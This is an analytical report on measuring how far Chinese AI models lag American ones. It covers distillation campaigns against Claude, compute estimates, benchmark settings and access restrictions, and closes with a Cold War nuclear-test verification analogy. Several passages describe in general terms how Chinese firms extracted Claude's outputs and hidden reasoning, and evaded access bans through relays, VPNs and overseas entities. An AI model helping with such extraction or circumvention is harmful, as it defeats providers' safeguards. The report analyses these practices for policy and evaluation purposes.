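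The claim about Kimi K3 could be true, but the timing would have been tight. Moonshot released K3 37 days after Anthropic released Fable 5. Training a model of that size normally takes months, so Fable's answers could have influenced only the last stages. Anthropic said Moonshot's requests went mostly to Opus models, and it mentioned an attempt on Fable only in its account of Z.ai. The agencies may have evidence from other sources.

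In *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, Cheung (2026) examined Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 and found detailed descriptions of distillation, including the unauthorised kind. These papers show that Chinese researchers know and use the technique, but not how much any particular model gained from it.

Chinese models sometimes call themselves Claude or ChatGPT, and Hindustan Times reports a measurable resemblance to American models. This is weaker evidence than it seems that developers collected outputs directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, because the web now contains a lot of text by American models, and a Chinese model could pick up their habits from that.

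The agencies inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of Chinese development. But the number of exchanges doesn't show how much a model improved. Interconnects points out that adding a teacher model's answers can make a student model worse, and that working out how to use them is a research problem.

### What a model can do, and what a country could do alone

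Even if Anthropic is right about every exchange, Chinese models can still do what the tests show. A model that finds a flaw in a web browser is just as useful, or as dangerous, whichever model's outputs it was trained on. A distilled model's score therefore counts in full for questions about present capability, such as which model to buy or what an attacker could do with one.

A test can't show how good Chinese models would be if Chinese developers had no American models to learn from. Nobody can observe that situation, so researchers can only estimate this independent capability.

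Both sides use present results to argue about what Chinese companies can do on their own. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that because Chinese companies distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us". Mao Ning's claim of self-reliance addresses the same issue. In February Anthropic argued that people wrongly took the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories as proof that American chip export controls had failed. Each model's score would be the same whether these three claims were right or wrong.

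The distinction matters most to anyone planning an American slowdown, who would need an estimate of independent capability as well as the measured lag.

One of Anthropic's accusations bears directly on scores. Anthropic reported that Moonshot had forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic's Claude models in ten days and shown users the answers as Kimi's. It made a similar accusation against DeepSeek. If so, an evaluator who tested a Chinese model through its developer's API might have measured Claude some of the time. Running downloaded weights, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, removes that doubt.

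### Sixteen times the computing power

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has estimated how much distillation helps China. ChinaTalk summarises the reasoning:

1. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the top Chinese ones, including what Chinese laboratories rent abroad.
2. Judging by how capability has grown with computing power in the past, this should put the Americans about 13 months ahead.
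3. Distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months, an estimate based partly on DeepSeek's experiments with R1.

That leaves 6.5 months, close to the seven-month average lag that Epoch AI measured.

A simple version of the calculation shows how much depends on each assumption. Sixteen is four doublings, so if a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth 3.25 months:

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(ratio of computing power)

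Subtracting the measured lag gives the number of months that distillation and every other form of catching up have to explain.

| Assumption | Lead from computing power | Measured lag | Months left to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Institute's figures | 13 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 9-fold advantage | 10.3 | 6.5 | 3.8 |
| 4-fold advantage | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0 |
| Chinese laboratories get twice as much from each chip | 9.8 | 6.5 | 3.3 |
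| Each doubling is worth 2.5 months | 10 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Each doubling is worth 4 months | 16 | 6.5 | 9.5 |
| Measured lag is 4 months | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Measured lag is 9 months | 13 | 9 | 4 |

The size of the American advantage in computing power is uncertain. Parrack's estimate was nine-fold. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* also uses 16-fold, but to compare the two countries as a whole rather than their top laboratories. American companies have more customers to serve. ChatGPT has more than twice as many users each week as ByteDance's chatbot has each month. If American companies spend a larger share of their computing power on customers than Chinese companies do, their advantage in research is smaller than 16-fold.

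The calculation also assumes that both sides use their chips equally well. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who sees little reason to expect laboratories with fewer chips to find better methods faster, and adds that those with more chips can run more experiments. Interconnects allows that Chinese laboratories may be slightly more efficient out of necessity. A twofold advantage in efficiency would halve the number of months left to explain.

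Epoch AI measures the lag using public release dates, but American companies often keep their models private for longer than Chinese companies do. ChinaTalk adds two months to account for this, which brings the lag to about nine months and leaves only four months to explain.

The last step seems the weakest because it credits distillation with all 6.5 months that China recovers, leaving nothing for published research, leaked ideas, or training data that gets cheaper a few months after American laboratories first buy it. ChinaTalk believes these channels also help China. If so, either distillation recovers less than 6.5 months or the lead from computing power is more than 13 months. The evidence from R1 is also indirect. In the experiment with 800,000 examples, DeepSeek trained a small student and had full access to the teacher, which was its own model. A Chinese laboratory trying to improve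 a frontier model with Claude's answers has a harder task.

Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington reached a similar result. According to Hindustan Times, he estimated that the gap, which researchers put at three to six months, could almost double without distillation. On that estimate, distillation narrows the gap by between three and six months. Most of the assumptions in the table also leave at least three months to explain, so the Institute's conclusion that Chinese developers gain from following American ones looks fairly safe, but the specific figure of 6.5 months for distillation does not.

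### Is reinforcement learning doing most of the work?

Lambert is the best-known critic of the view that distillation explains China's progress. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts at a task. Another model can't make these attempts for it, and they use most of the computing power. The leading models depend heavily on this stage. Hindustan Times reports that American companies now use over half of their computing resources for it and related techniques, up from 5% in early 2024.

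Lambert made this argument in February, when Anthropic had counted only 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek. He expected them to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. He took MiniMax's and Moonshot's campaigns more seriously and estimated that they produced 150 to 400 billion tokens. By comparison, Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens for the stage of training in which a model imitates examples. Even so, Lambert did not think distillation was crucial. Anthropic's later counts are more than ten times as high in total, but he still held this view in August. Z.ai had by then attributed GLM-5.3's improvement entirely to more training after the base model was finished, and Lambert wrote in Interconnects that a laboratory can't simply "distill" practice environments or the systems for running them.

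DeepSeek has shown that reinforcement learning can work without a teacher model. In January 2025 it published R1-Zero, a version of R1 that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples to start from, though its writing was harder to read than R1's.

These are good reasons to doubt that Chinese progress would stop without American models. Distillation can still matter, though, because a few good examples can greatly reduce the compute needed for reinforcement learning. Suppose a model solves a type of problem once in 1,000 attempts. With 16 attempts at each problem, it has a 1.6% chance of solving it at least once, so training usually has no success to reward. If a teacher model's examples raise its success rate to 5% per attempt, that chance rises to 56%.

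Anthropic's September report also weakens Lambert's point about environments. If Alibaba used Claude to help build environments, and Z.ai used it to write tasks and grade answers, American models helped with the reinforcement learning too. Lambert himself noted in August that American data companies were selling training environments to Chinese laboratories. That is another form of help, though it isn't distillation.

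ByteDance is a rough point of comparison. In July its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that the company would not distil other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* gives two reported reasons: fear of the White House, and Zhang's belief that copying Claude could narrow the gap but would rarely let ByteDance pull ahead. Hindustan Times adds that Zhang accepted that the decision was causing ByteDance to fall behind. If giving up distillation noticeably sets back a company that large, the technique is probably worth more than Lambert suggests, at least in the short run.

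Zhang's belief that imitators can't overtake is plausible for a laboratory that only copies. But a laboratory can also continue training its model with reinforcement learning after the model has learned what it can from another model's outputs. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was once better than the larger Opus, and thinks training on Opus's outputs was a big part of the reason.

### Are distilled models narrower than their scores suggest?

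A model trained on another model's coding answers might do well on coding tests without learning much else. Some evidence fits this. The campaigns that Anthropic described concentrated on coding and tool use, and ChinaTalk observes that these are the areas where Chinese models are closest to American ones. Kimi K3 led a coding leaderboard but was far behind in cyber security. But customers also pay for coding, so Chinese developers would probably have concentrated on it even without copying. Lambert thinks GLM-5.3 is probably narrower than the best American models, and he attributes this to what Z.ai chose to prioritize.

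Anthropic, by contrast, reports from its own research that a distilled model's gains can spread beyond the subjects of the copied exchanges, because general reasoning helps with almost every task. It says the model can even improve at dangerous work in biology or cyber security when the exchanges contain little about either. Anthropic did not publish the data in its report, and the finding supports its case for stricter rules. If the finding is correct, though, distilled models should be capable across more subjects than critics expect.

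A direct test would use two copies of the same open-weight model. Researchers would train one on a stronger model's coding answers and the other through reinforcement learning on coding tasks, stopping when both had the same score on a public coding test. They would then give both copies unfamiliar programming work and tests in other subjects. If the copy trained on the stronger model's answers did worse, its coding score would have overstated its ability.

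Until someone runs that experiment, evaluators who suspect that a model's skills are narrow would do better to test it on a wider range of tasks. A model that has learned only to code will do badly on the other tasks, whether it learned from Claude's outputs or from its own attempts. If evaluators also lowered its score because it was trained on Claude's outputs, they would be counting the same weakness twice.

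### What the new defences could reveal

American companies made distillation much harder in the autumn of 2026. On 12 October Anthropic announced that distillers were extracting 90% to 99% fewer tokens of Claude's reasoning than before, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. OpenAI's testers had recovered its models' hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts, and ChinaTalk reports that new protections cut this to under 1%.

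The new defences create something close to an experiment on independent capability. If training on American models' answers saves Chinese developers six months, the lag should grow once they lose access to those answers, but if their models' capability comes almost entirely from reinforcement learning, the lag should barely change. Before the new defences, the lag seemed to be shrinking. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* cites a study by the UK's AI Security Institute that put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind by July, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

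The result will take time to appear. Even if Chinese developers stopped improving, the lag could grow by only one month per month. Anthropic introduced one of its main restrictions on 31 August, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, so by early December that restriction could have added about three months at most. If Chinese developers continued at half the American pace, the restriction would have added only a month and a half by then, and the lag would not grow by 6.5 months until October 2027. Estimates of a single model's lag can be uncertain by several months. Chinese laboratories can also keep training on the answers they have already collected.

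Tom's Hardware reports that, at the same time, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting computing power to Chinese companies, and Z.ai allegedly delayed releases because it had fewer advanced chips. The article suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. If they do, the tighter rules may be as much a cause as the defences. New American models and revised tests also make the gap look larger.

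Comparing companies and skills would help separate these causes. ByteDance says it had already stopped distilling other companies' models, so the defences should affect it less than they affect Alibaba or Moonshot, while a chip shortage should affect all three. The defences mostly hide Claude's reasoning but leave its final answers and much of its coding work visible, so they should slow progress in mathematics and science more than in coding.

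| What evaluators find in 2027 | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Alibaba and Moonshot fall behind, ByteDance does not | Distillation was important |
| All three fall behind by similar amounts | Fewer chips or faster American progress |
| Mathematics and science slow down more than coding | Hidden American reasoning was valuable training data |
| Nobody falls behind, although extraction has dropped at every American company | Distillation was worth less than the Institute estimated |
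| Nobody falls behind, but extraction has moved to other companies | The defences did not test the question |

The last two rows look the same to outsiders. Anthropic counts extraction only on its own platform, so telling the two apart would require figures from OpenAI, Google and the cloud companies that resell their models.

Defences against distillation could also distort the comparison. The US agencies advised companies to alter their answers to suspected distillers, and Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) notes that companies can move suspects to a weaker model without telling them. A Chinese scientist who sends an American model thousands of similar questions to test it could look much like a distiller, and might record a score that is too low.

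## Can each side test the other's best models fairly?

A scientist who doubts a published score needs access to the model to rerun the test. American scientists can usually get access to the Chinese models, but Chinese scientists often can't get access to the American ones, at least not openly.

### Downloading and renting

CAISI downloads the Chinese models' weights and runs them on its own servers, so nobody can swap the model halfway through a test. A Chinese laboratory with enough chips can download the same weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and repeat any of the tests on Chinese models whose questions are public.

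Tests of American models are harder to repeat. Even CAISI reaches these models through APIs, so it has to trust each company to serve the model it names. Chinese laboratories officially lack even that access. OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* lists neither mainland China nor Hong Kong, and says OpenAI may block or suspend accounts used from unlisted places.

Anthropic's rules are stricter. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) excludes organizations under Chinese control wherever they operate, including any that are more than half owned by companies based in China. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* reports that Anthropic calls itself the only frontier developer with such a rule. A Chinese-owned evaluator in Singapore, which is on OpenAI's list, might therefore be able to test GPT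 models but not Claude.

The rules depend on residence and ownership, so a Chinese citizen at a British university should be eligible to use Claude. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that some users lost their accounts after identity checks with Chinese passports, while others kept them. Those who lost them may have opened their accounts in China. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists creating an account from an unsupported location as grounds for a ban.

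The use restrictions in Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers from training competing models, but don't mention benchmarking. The terms also bar Anthropic from training on what customers send. This partly addresses the worry that American companies could learn from an evaluator's private questions, although outsiders have to trust Anthropic to comply.

SuperCLUE publishes scores for American models, so the restrictions don't stop every Chinese evaluator. The Financial Times found that Chinese companies had several ways around them, according to Free Press Journal. Ant gave employees Claude accounts linked to its Singapore entity, and ByteDance reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions they used through virtual private networks. These practices reportedly break neither country's laws, but they breach Anthropic's terms. A state institute would find it awkward to publish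 a method that relied on such access, and Anthropic could close the account during a test.

Many users in China instead go through relays, servers that pool accounts and pass on requests from several customers. Help Net Security's *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* (2026) reports that the security company Team Cymru counted more than 80,000 of them. China's Ministry of State Security has warned that relays may swap one model for another and keep users' data, according to TechRadar's *The great AI Irony*. Jiang's *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (2026) also mentions fears of illicit data trading.

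Either practice would spoil a test. Suppose an American model's true score is 90%, but the relay secretly sends a fifth of the questions to a cheaper model that scores 70%. The evaluator would record 86% and might never find out why. The relay's operator could also sell the questions.

### Chinese models without weights

CAISI can download a model to test only if the developer publishes the weights, and several Chinese companies have stopped doing so for their best models. Jordamøn (2026), in *The open-source runway*, dates Alibaba's change to September 2025, when Qwen3-Max became its first major model to launch without open weights. Alibaba kept the weights of its later flagships private until at least April 2026. Z.ai, which publishes the weights of its main models, offered GLM-5-Turbo only as a service. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributes the change to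 a need for revenue.

Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* notes that ByteDance's top products are closed too. An evaluator who tests only downloadable models could therefore miss the strongest Chinese one. In March 2026, the highest-ranked Chinese model on Arena was ByteDance's closed Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview. CAISI called DeepSeek V4 the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, so one it had not evaluated could be stronger.

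To test a closed Chinese model, an American evaluator has to send questions to the developer's servers. The questions could leak, or the developer could swap in a different model. A Chinese evaluator faces the same risks when testing a closed American model. The difference is that the Chinese companies are willing to sell access to foreigners.

The Chinese government may also restrict downloads. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 40 technologies and immediately required companies to register exports of them, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the draft covers models that were trained on "important data" and either have at least two trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. The article gives Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max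 as examples of models that large.

The draft also provides for streamlined open-source export procedures, such as automatic licences, so free downloads may well continue. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) adds that the controls would not cover API access. If China did stop the downloads, each side would have to pay for API access to the other's best models. Access would then be more equal, but only because American evaluators would have less of it than they do now.

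Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* reports that in June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The government later eased the rule for Fable, but in July Mythos was still available only to selected American organizations.

### Finished or released?

Most estimates of the lag date a model from its release, which can come long after the developer has a working version. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. Fable 5, which scaling01 places within about a point of Mythos Preview on the ECI, reached the public on 9 June, 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff first had Mythos Preview. Nathan Lambert says Z.ai waits only days to release a model.

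Dating models by completion changes the lag according to a simple formula:

lag between finished models = lag between releases + American wait − Chinese wait

The wait is the time between finishing a model and releasing it. If both countries' developers wait six weeks, the lag stays the same. The table shows what happens when the Chinese developer waits one week.

| American wait | Example | Added to the lag |
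|---|---|---|
| 1 week | Same as the Chinese developer | 0 |
| 6 weeks | Mythos Preview, from internal use to announcement | 5 weeks |
| 10 weeks | Hypothetical | 9 weeks, or about 2 months |
| 15 weeks | From internal use of Mythos Preview to the release of Fable 5 | 14 weeks, or about 3 months |

Because of this difference in waiting, ChinaTalk adds two months to Epoch AI's seven-month average lag. The same correction would raise CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 from eight months to ten.

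scaling01 suggests adding about one month to account for more thorough American safety testing. The direction of this correction is probably right, but its size is one author's personal estimate. If Chinese developers wait one week, a two-month correction would require American developers to wait about ten weeks on average, and Mythos Preview alone can't establish an average.

Which American model's wait matters depends on how the lag is measured. Kimi K3's backward-looking lag on the ECI was counted from GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, so correcting it requires knowing how long OpenAI held those two models. Anthropic's wait with Mythos Preview matters only for a forward-looking lag, because Mythos Preview is the model that China has yet to match.

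A constant difference in waiting times would shift every lag by the same number of months, leaving the trend unchanged. But if American developers' extra wait grew each year, China would seem to catch up. Suppose Chinese developers always finish a comparable model nine months after American ones. If American developers wait one month longer than Chinese ones this year and three months longer next year, the published lag falls from eight months to six, even though neither country's research has changed pace.

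scaling01 suspects that this made Kimi K3 look closer to the frontier than it was. On this account, American companies were holding back their best models because the legal position on releasing them was uncertain. This is plausible, since Fable 5 had been out for only five weeks and OpenAI and Anthropic may well have had stronger models in progress. But outsiders couldn't check it then, and Chinese companies may have unreleased models too.

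Completion is also harder to date than release. Developers keep training and adjusting a model after employees begin to use it, and scaling01 isn't certain that the February version of Mythos Preview was the one Anthropic later described. The release date is the right one for someone choosing a model to use. The completion date matters more for planning a slowdown, which depends on how far the laboratories have got, but only the developers can supply that date.

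### Six settings

An evaluator with access to a model still has to decide how to run it, and each decision can change the score. CAISI's reports on DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 give enough detail to examine six of these decisions.

Reasoning effort, the amount of thinking a model does before it answers, can affect test results more than the model's country of origin. CAISI set every model to its highest level, called "xhigh" for OpenAI's models and "max" for Anthropic's and DeepSeek's. Each company defines its own levels, so one model's top level may use far more computation than another's.

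With reasoning turned off, GLM-5.2 answered 46% of the GPQA-Diamond science questions correctly in *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), compared with 91% in CAISI's test. Reasoning may not account for the whole difference, because Martorell and colleagues also told the models to reply with only the letter of an answer.

The token budget limits how much a model can read and write during a long task. CAISI gives full weight to tokens the model writes, 23% to tokens it reads for the first time, and an extra 2% to everything it reads, including repeats. Suppose a model writes 200,000 tokens and reads 300,000 new ones, and rereading the conversation at every step brings its total reading to 5 million. It has used 200,000 + 69,000 + 100,000 = 369,000 weighted tokens, within CAISI's limit of 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified. If it wrote twice as much, it would exceed the limit.

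A limit like this hurts models that need more words to reach the same answer, and scaling01 thinks Kimi K3 still reasons less efficiently than American models. DeepSeek could reply that its tokens are cheaper. It charged $3.48 per million output tokens for V4, against $4.50 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, so the same money bought about 29% more output. CAISI compared the full cost of tasks that both models solved and found V4 cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, so a limit in dollars would probably help V4 against GPT-5.4 mini.

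CAISI tests every model in the same general scaffold, ReAct. This can favour some models, because developers train their models to work well in particular scaffolds. That may be why V4 lost more points than Claude Opus 4.6 when CAISI tested both on SWE-Bench Verified. If each developer supplied its own scaffold, the test would come closer to measuring each model's best performance, but the scores would also depend on how good each scaffold was.

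Running a model at lower numerical precision is cheaper, but the rounding can make the model slightly worse. A model of Kimi K3's size, 2.8 trillion parameters, takes up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter and half that at 8 bits. To check that the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2, known as FP8, was not much worse, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published results on GPQA-Diamond and on AIME 2026, a school mathematics contest.

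This check would reveal a badly configured model, but it could miss a small loss. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, which gives CAISI's score a standard error of 2 points, so a loss of 2 or 3 points could easily be mistaken for chance. Both tests also consist of short questions, so they could miss small errors that add up in long tasks. If rounding caused a fatal mistake in one step out of 200, a model would get through a 100-step task without one only about 61% of the time.

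The same model can score differently on different hosting services, because hosts choose their own precision, limits and filters. CAISI avoided this for the Chinese models by running them itself, and warns that the developers' APIs might give different results, especially in tests of security and safeguards. Martorell and colleagues used OpenRouter, which passes requests to many hosts. They tried to keep each model on one host so that they wouldn't mistake a change of host for a change in the model's behaviour, but availability problems forced them to move DeepSeek V4 Pro to another host during the experiment.

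Z.ai's prompt template raised GLM-5.2's score on OTIS-AIME 2025, a mathematics benchmark, by 5–10%. Without it, GLM-5.2 would have scored roughly 89–94%, and its gap to GPT-5.5 would have been roughly 6–11 points instead of 1.4.

CAISI doesn't seem to have given the American models a similar advantage. GPT-5.5's mathematics scores in the July report match those in the May report on DeepSeek V4, so CAISI probably didn't retest it with new wording. This choice by an American agency narrowed the American lead, which is evidence against the suspicion that CAISI always chooses settings that make Chinese models look bad.

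### Safeguards on or off

Developers try to stop misuse by training the model to refuse some requests, and they may add separate programs that screen requests and answers. CAISI calls the trained refusals model-level safeguards and the screening programs system-level safeguards.

CAISI ran its capability tests on versions of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview with the system-level safeguards (separate screening programs) turned off. It left the trained refusals in place for all models. GLM-5.2 has no separate screening programs when someone runs it on their own server, so CAISI tested both sides' models without them. This is a fair way to compare what the models can do, but it doesn't measure what an ordinary customer can get from them.

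The distinction matters most in cyber security, where screening programs are likely to block a test question because it looks like an attack. The table uses CAISI's scores on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking puzzles, to show what would happen if safeguards blocked a given share of GPT-5.5's questions at random and the evaluator counted the blocked questions as failures.

| Share of questions blocked | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 | American lead in points |
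|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 39.3% | 31.2 |
| 30% | 49.4% | 39.3% | 10.1 |
| 44% | 39.5% | 39.3% | 0.2 |
| 60% | 28.2% | 39.3% | −11.1 |

These shares are hypothetical, but Chinese evaluators do face this problem. Only OpenAI and Anthropic can turn off the screening on their own models, and neither is likely to do so for a Chinese institute, which they don't accept as a customer. A Chinese evaluator who tested the public versions could honestly report a much smaller American lead in cyber security, or none.

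An attacker choosing a tool might care more about that result than about CAISI's. The American model may be better at developing exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws, but its public version is no use to an attacker if it blocks the request. In a separate test of safeguards, GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that involved developing exploits.

School mathematics rarely triggers safeguards, so a Chinese evaluator with ordinary API access could repeat CAISI's tests in that subject fairly closely.

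### One benchmark for Kimi K3

UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. They say "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" limited their choice of tests, but give no details.

The evaluators probably faced two difficulties. If the model ran on Moonshot's computers, they would have had to reveal any private questions to Moonshot. Computing capacity was also short, and testing could require a lot of it. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the launch because demand had overwhelmed its systems. The simulated attack on a company network allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, or a billion over ten attempts.

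Because of the limits, the estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability depends on ExploitBench, whose tasks all involve flaws in one piece of software, the Chrome browser's V8 engine. If Kimi K3 is unusually good or bad at attacking browsers, the estimate will misstate its general cyber ability.

In CAISI's results for GLM-5.2, the size of its gap with GPT-5.5 depended on the benchmark. GPT-5.5's odds of success were about 2.5 times GLM-5.2's on ExploitBench but 3.7 times on CTF-Archive-Diamond. An evaluator with only ExploitBench would have found a smaller gap than one who also had CTF-Archive-Diamond.

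This weakness could have been temporary. Moonshot has since published the weights, and TechInformed reports that the licence permits others to use and modify the model. Evaluators can now run the missing tests on their own computers without showing Moonshot the questions. But the joint assessment's August update still bases the overall estimate on ExploitBench alone.

### A panel with no American lead

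The American lead disappeared under the conditions that Martorell and colleagues chose for PowerBench. The researchers, most of them in Buenos Aires, tested whether 12 American and 12 Chinese models refuse requests to gain power over others, and whether the user's nationality makes a difference. To check that the two groups were about equally capable, they gave all 24, with reasoning turned off, 198 questions from GPQA-Diamond and 200 from MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test.

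The American models averaged 58.2 and the Chinese models 60.4. If the two groups were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least that large about half the time (p = 0.53), so the result doesn't show that the Chinese group was better. With only 12 models on each side, the margin of error on the difference is about 7 points.

The choice of models clearly helped to remove the gap. Martorell and colleagues wanted a range of developers and picked only models that allow reasoning to be switched off. The American group included small, cheap models such as Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, but no Fable or Opus model. The Chinese group also included some small models, along with leading ones such as Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Without Nova 2 Lite and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, the two lowest scorers, the American average would rise to 60.6, about level with the Chinese one.

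Turning reasoning off also changed the order of the models. Kimi K2.6 scored highest of the 24 models with 77.4, ahead of Anthropic's Sonnet 5 with 74.0 and almost 10 points ahead of its successor, Kimi K3. Kimi K3 is the stronger model in normal use, so a test that ranks it far below Kimi K2.6 is a poor guide to which country has the best models.

None of this is a mistake in PowerBench, which needed two similar groups and treats the scores only as a relative ranking under its own conditions. But someone could truthfully cite the two averages to show that 12 Chinese models matched 12 American ones on standard tests, and readers would probably conclude that China had caught up.

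Both the choice of models and the lack of reasoning differ from CAISI's tests, so it isn't possible to say how much each contributed to the effect. Running the same 24 models with reasoning on would separate the two. If the averages stayed close, the choice of models would be the main explanation. If the American models pulled ahead, that would mean turning reasoning off had hidden part of their lead.

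## Have rival states settled a disputed measurement before?

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union argued for more than a decade about the size of Soviet underground nuclear tests. American officials said some tests had probably broken a treaty. Many American seismologists replied that the officials were misreading their instruments. In 1988 each country let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site, and two years later both ratified the treaty.

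### The limit and the accusation

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It limited underground nuclear tests to a yield (the energy an explosion releases) of 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit had little to do with what anyone could measure. According to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, the head of the American arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100. Henry Kissinger raised the offer to 150 because the defence secretary would accept nothing lower.

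Both countries said they were observing the limit from 1976, although the US Senate did not consent to the treaty until 1990. From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The main evidence came from seismometers outside the Soviet Union, and turning their readings into a yield took three steps:

1. Seismologists measured the height of the P waves, the first waves to arrive, which travel through the Earth much as sound travels through air.
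2. They took the logarithm, corrected for distance and averaged the results from many stations. This gave the explosion's magnitude, written m_b.
3. They converted the magnitude into kilotons with a formula based on explosions of known yield.

The trouble was in the third step. The United States knew the yields of its own tests and some French ones, but very few Soviet ones. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, explains that without a correction, American analysts were measuring Soviet explosions as if they had happened in Nevada.

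### The rock under Nevada

The rock deep beneath the Nevada test site is unusually hot and may be partly molten, so it absorbs much of the energy of P waves. The rock beneath the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is old, cold and solid, and P waves pass through it easily. The same bomb therefore produces a larger reading when tested at Semipalatinsk than when tested in Nevada.

The Americans had already seen the Nevada formula overestimate the yield of one of their own bombs. In 1965 they exploded an 80-kiloton device called LONGSHOT on an Alaskan island, and the formula put its yield at 300 kilotons.

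Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give a formula for each site, where Y is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10:

Nevada: m_b = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

Semipalatinsk: m_b = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

For a recorded seismic magnitude of 6.1, the Nevada formula gives log Y = (6.1 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.69, a yield of about 490 kilotons, which is more than three times the limit. The Semipalatinsk formula gives log Y = (6.1 − 4.45) / 0.75 = 2.2, a yield of about 160 kilotons, which is close enough to the limit that the test could have been lawful, with a small measurement error.

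An analyst who has only the Nevada formula can allow for the difference by subtracting a fixed amount, called the bias correction, from every Soviet magnitude before applying the formula. The table uses the two formulas to show how different corrections change the estimated yields of explosions at Semipalatinsk.

| True yield (kilotons) | Magnitude | Estimate with no correction | Estimate after subtracting 0.2 | Estimate after subtracting 0.4 |
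|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.72 | 169 | 96 | 54 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 321 | 182 | 103 |
| 150 | 6.08 | 467 | 264 | 150 |

These formulas come from papers published in 1981 and 1992, and the US government kept its own constants secret. The table therefore shows roughly how large the error could be, but officials would have seen different estimates.

### Half a correction

In 1977 a scientific panel advising the US Air Force agreed that the seismic magnitudes of Soviet tests needed a correction, but recommended only about half of what the data suggested. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, say the government chose a correction of 0.2 by "bureaucratic fiat", when the evidence pointed to at least 0.40. Van der Vink and Paine are more sympathetic, saying the panel wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. That approach is sensible for flagging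 possible violations but poor for proving them, because it makes some lawful tests look unlawful.

Seismologists could check the correction with a different kind of wave. Rayleigh waves travel along the Earth's surface and largely avoid the hot rock deep below Nevada. Evernden and Marsh compared them with P waves for 33 Soviet explosions. Without a correction, the yields estimated from P waves were three to four times those estimated from Rayleigh waves. A correction of about 0.45 made the two estimates agree for Semipalatinsk.

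The seismologists who rejected the accusation still got different answers. Evernden and Marsh estimated that the largest recent explosions at Semipalatinsk averaged about 175 kilotons, and thought that the type of rock or small errors in the formulas might explain the excess over the 150-kiloton limit. The Office of Technology Assessment published a calculation by Lynn Sykes of Columbia University and colleagues that put the average of the six largest at about 150. But this 25-kiloton difference is small compared with the error from using the Nevada formula uncorrected.

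Even a perfect correction would leave some scatter. The usual estimate was that P waves gave a yield accurate to within a factor of two, so 95% of readings for a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests could appear to exceed the limit, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about the same number appeared to exceed the limit.

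Combining three independent methods, each accurate to a factor of two, reduces the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.5, but only if the errors are random. Averaging more P-wave readings does not fix a wrong correction for the rock.

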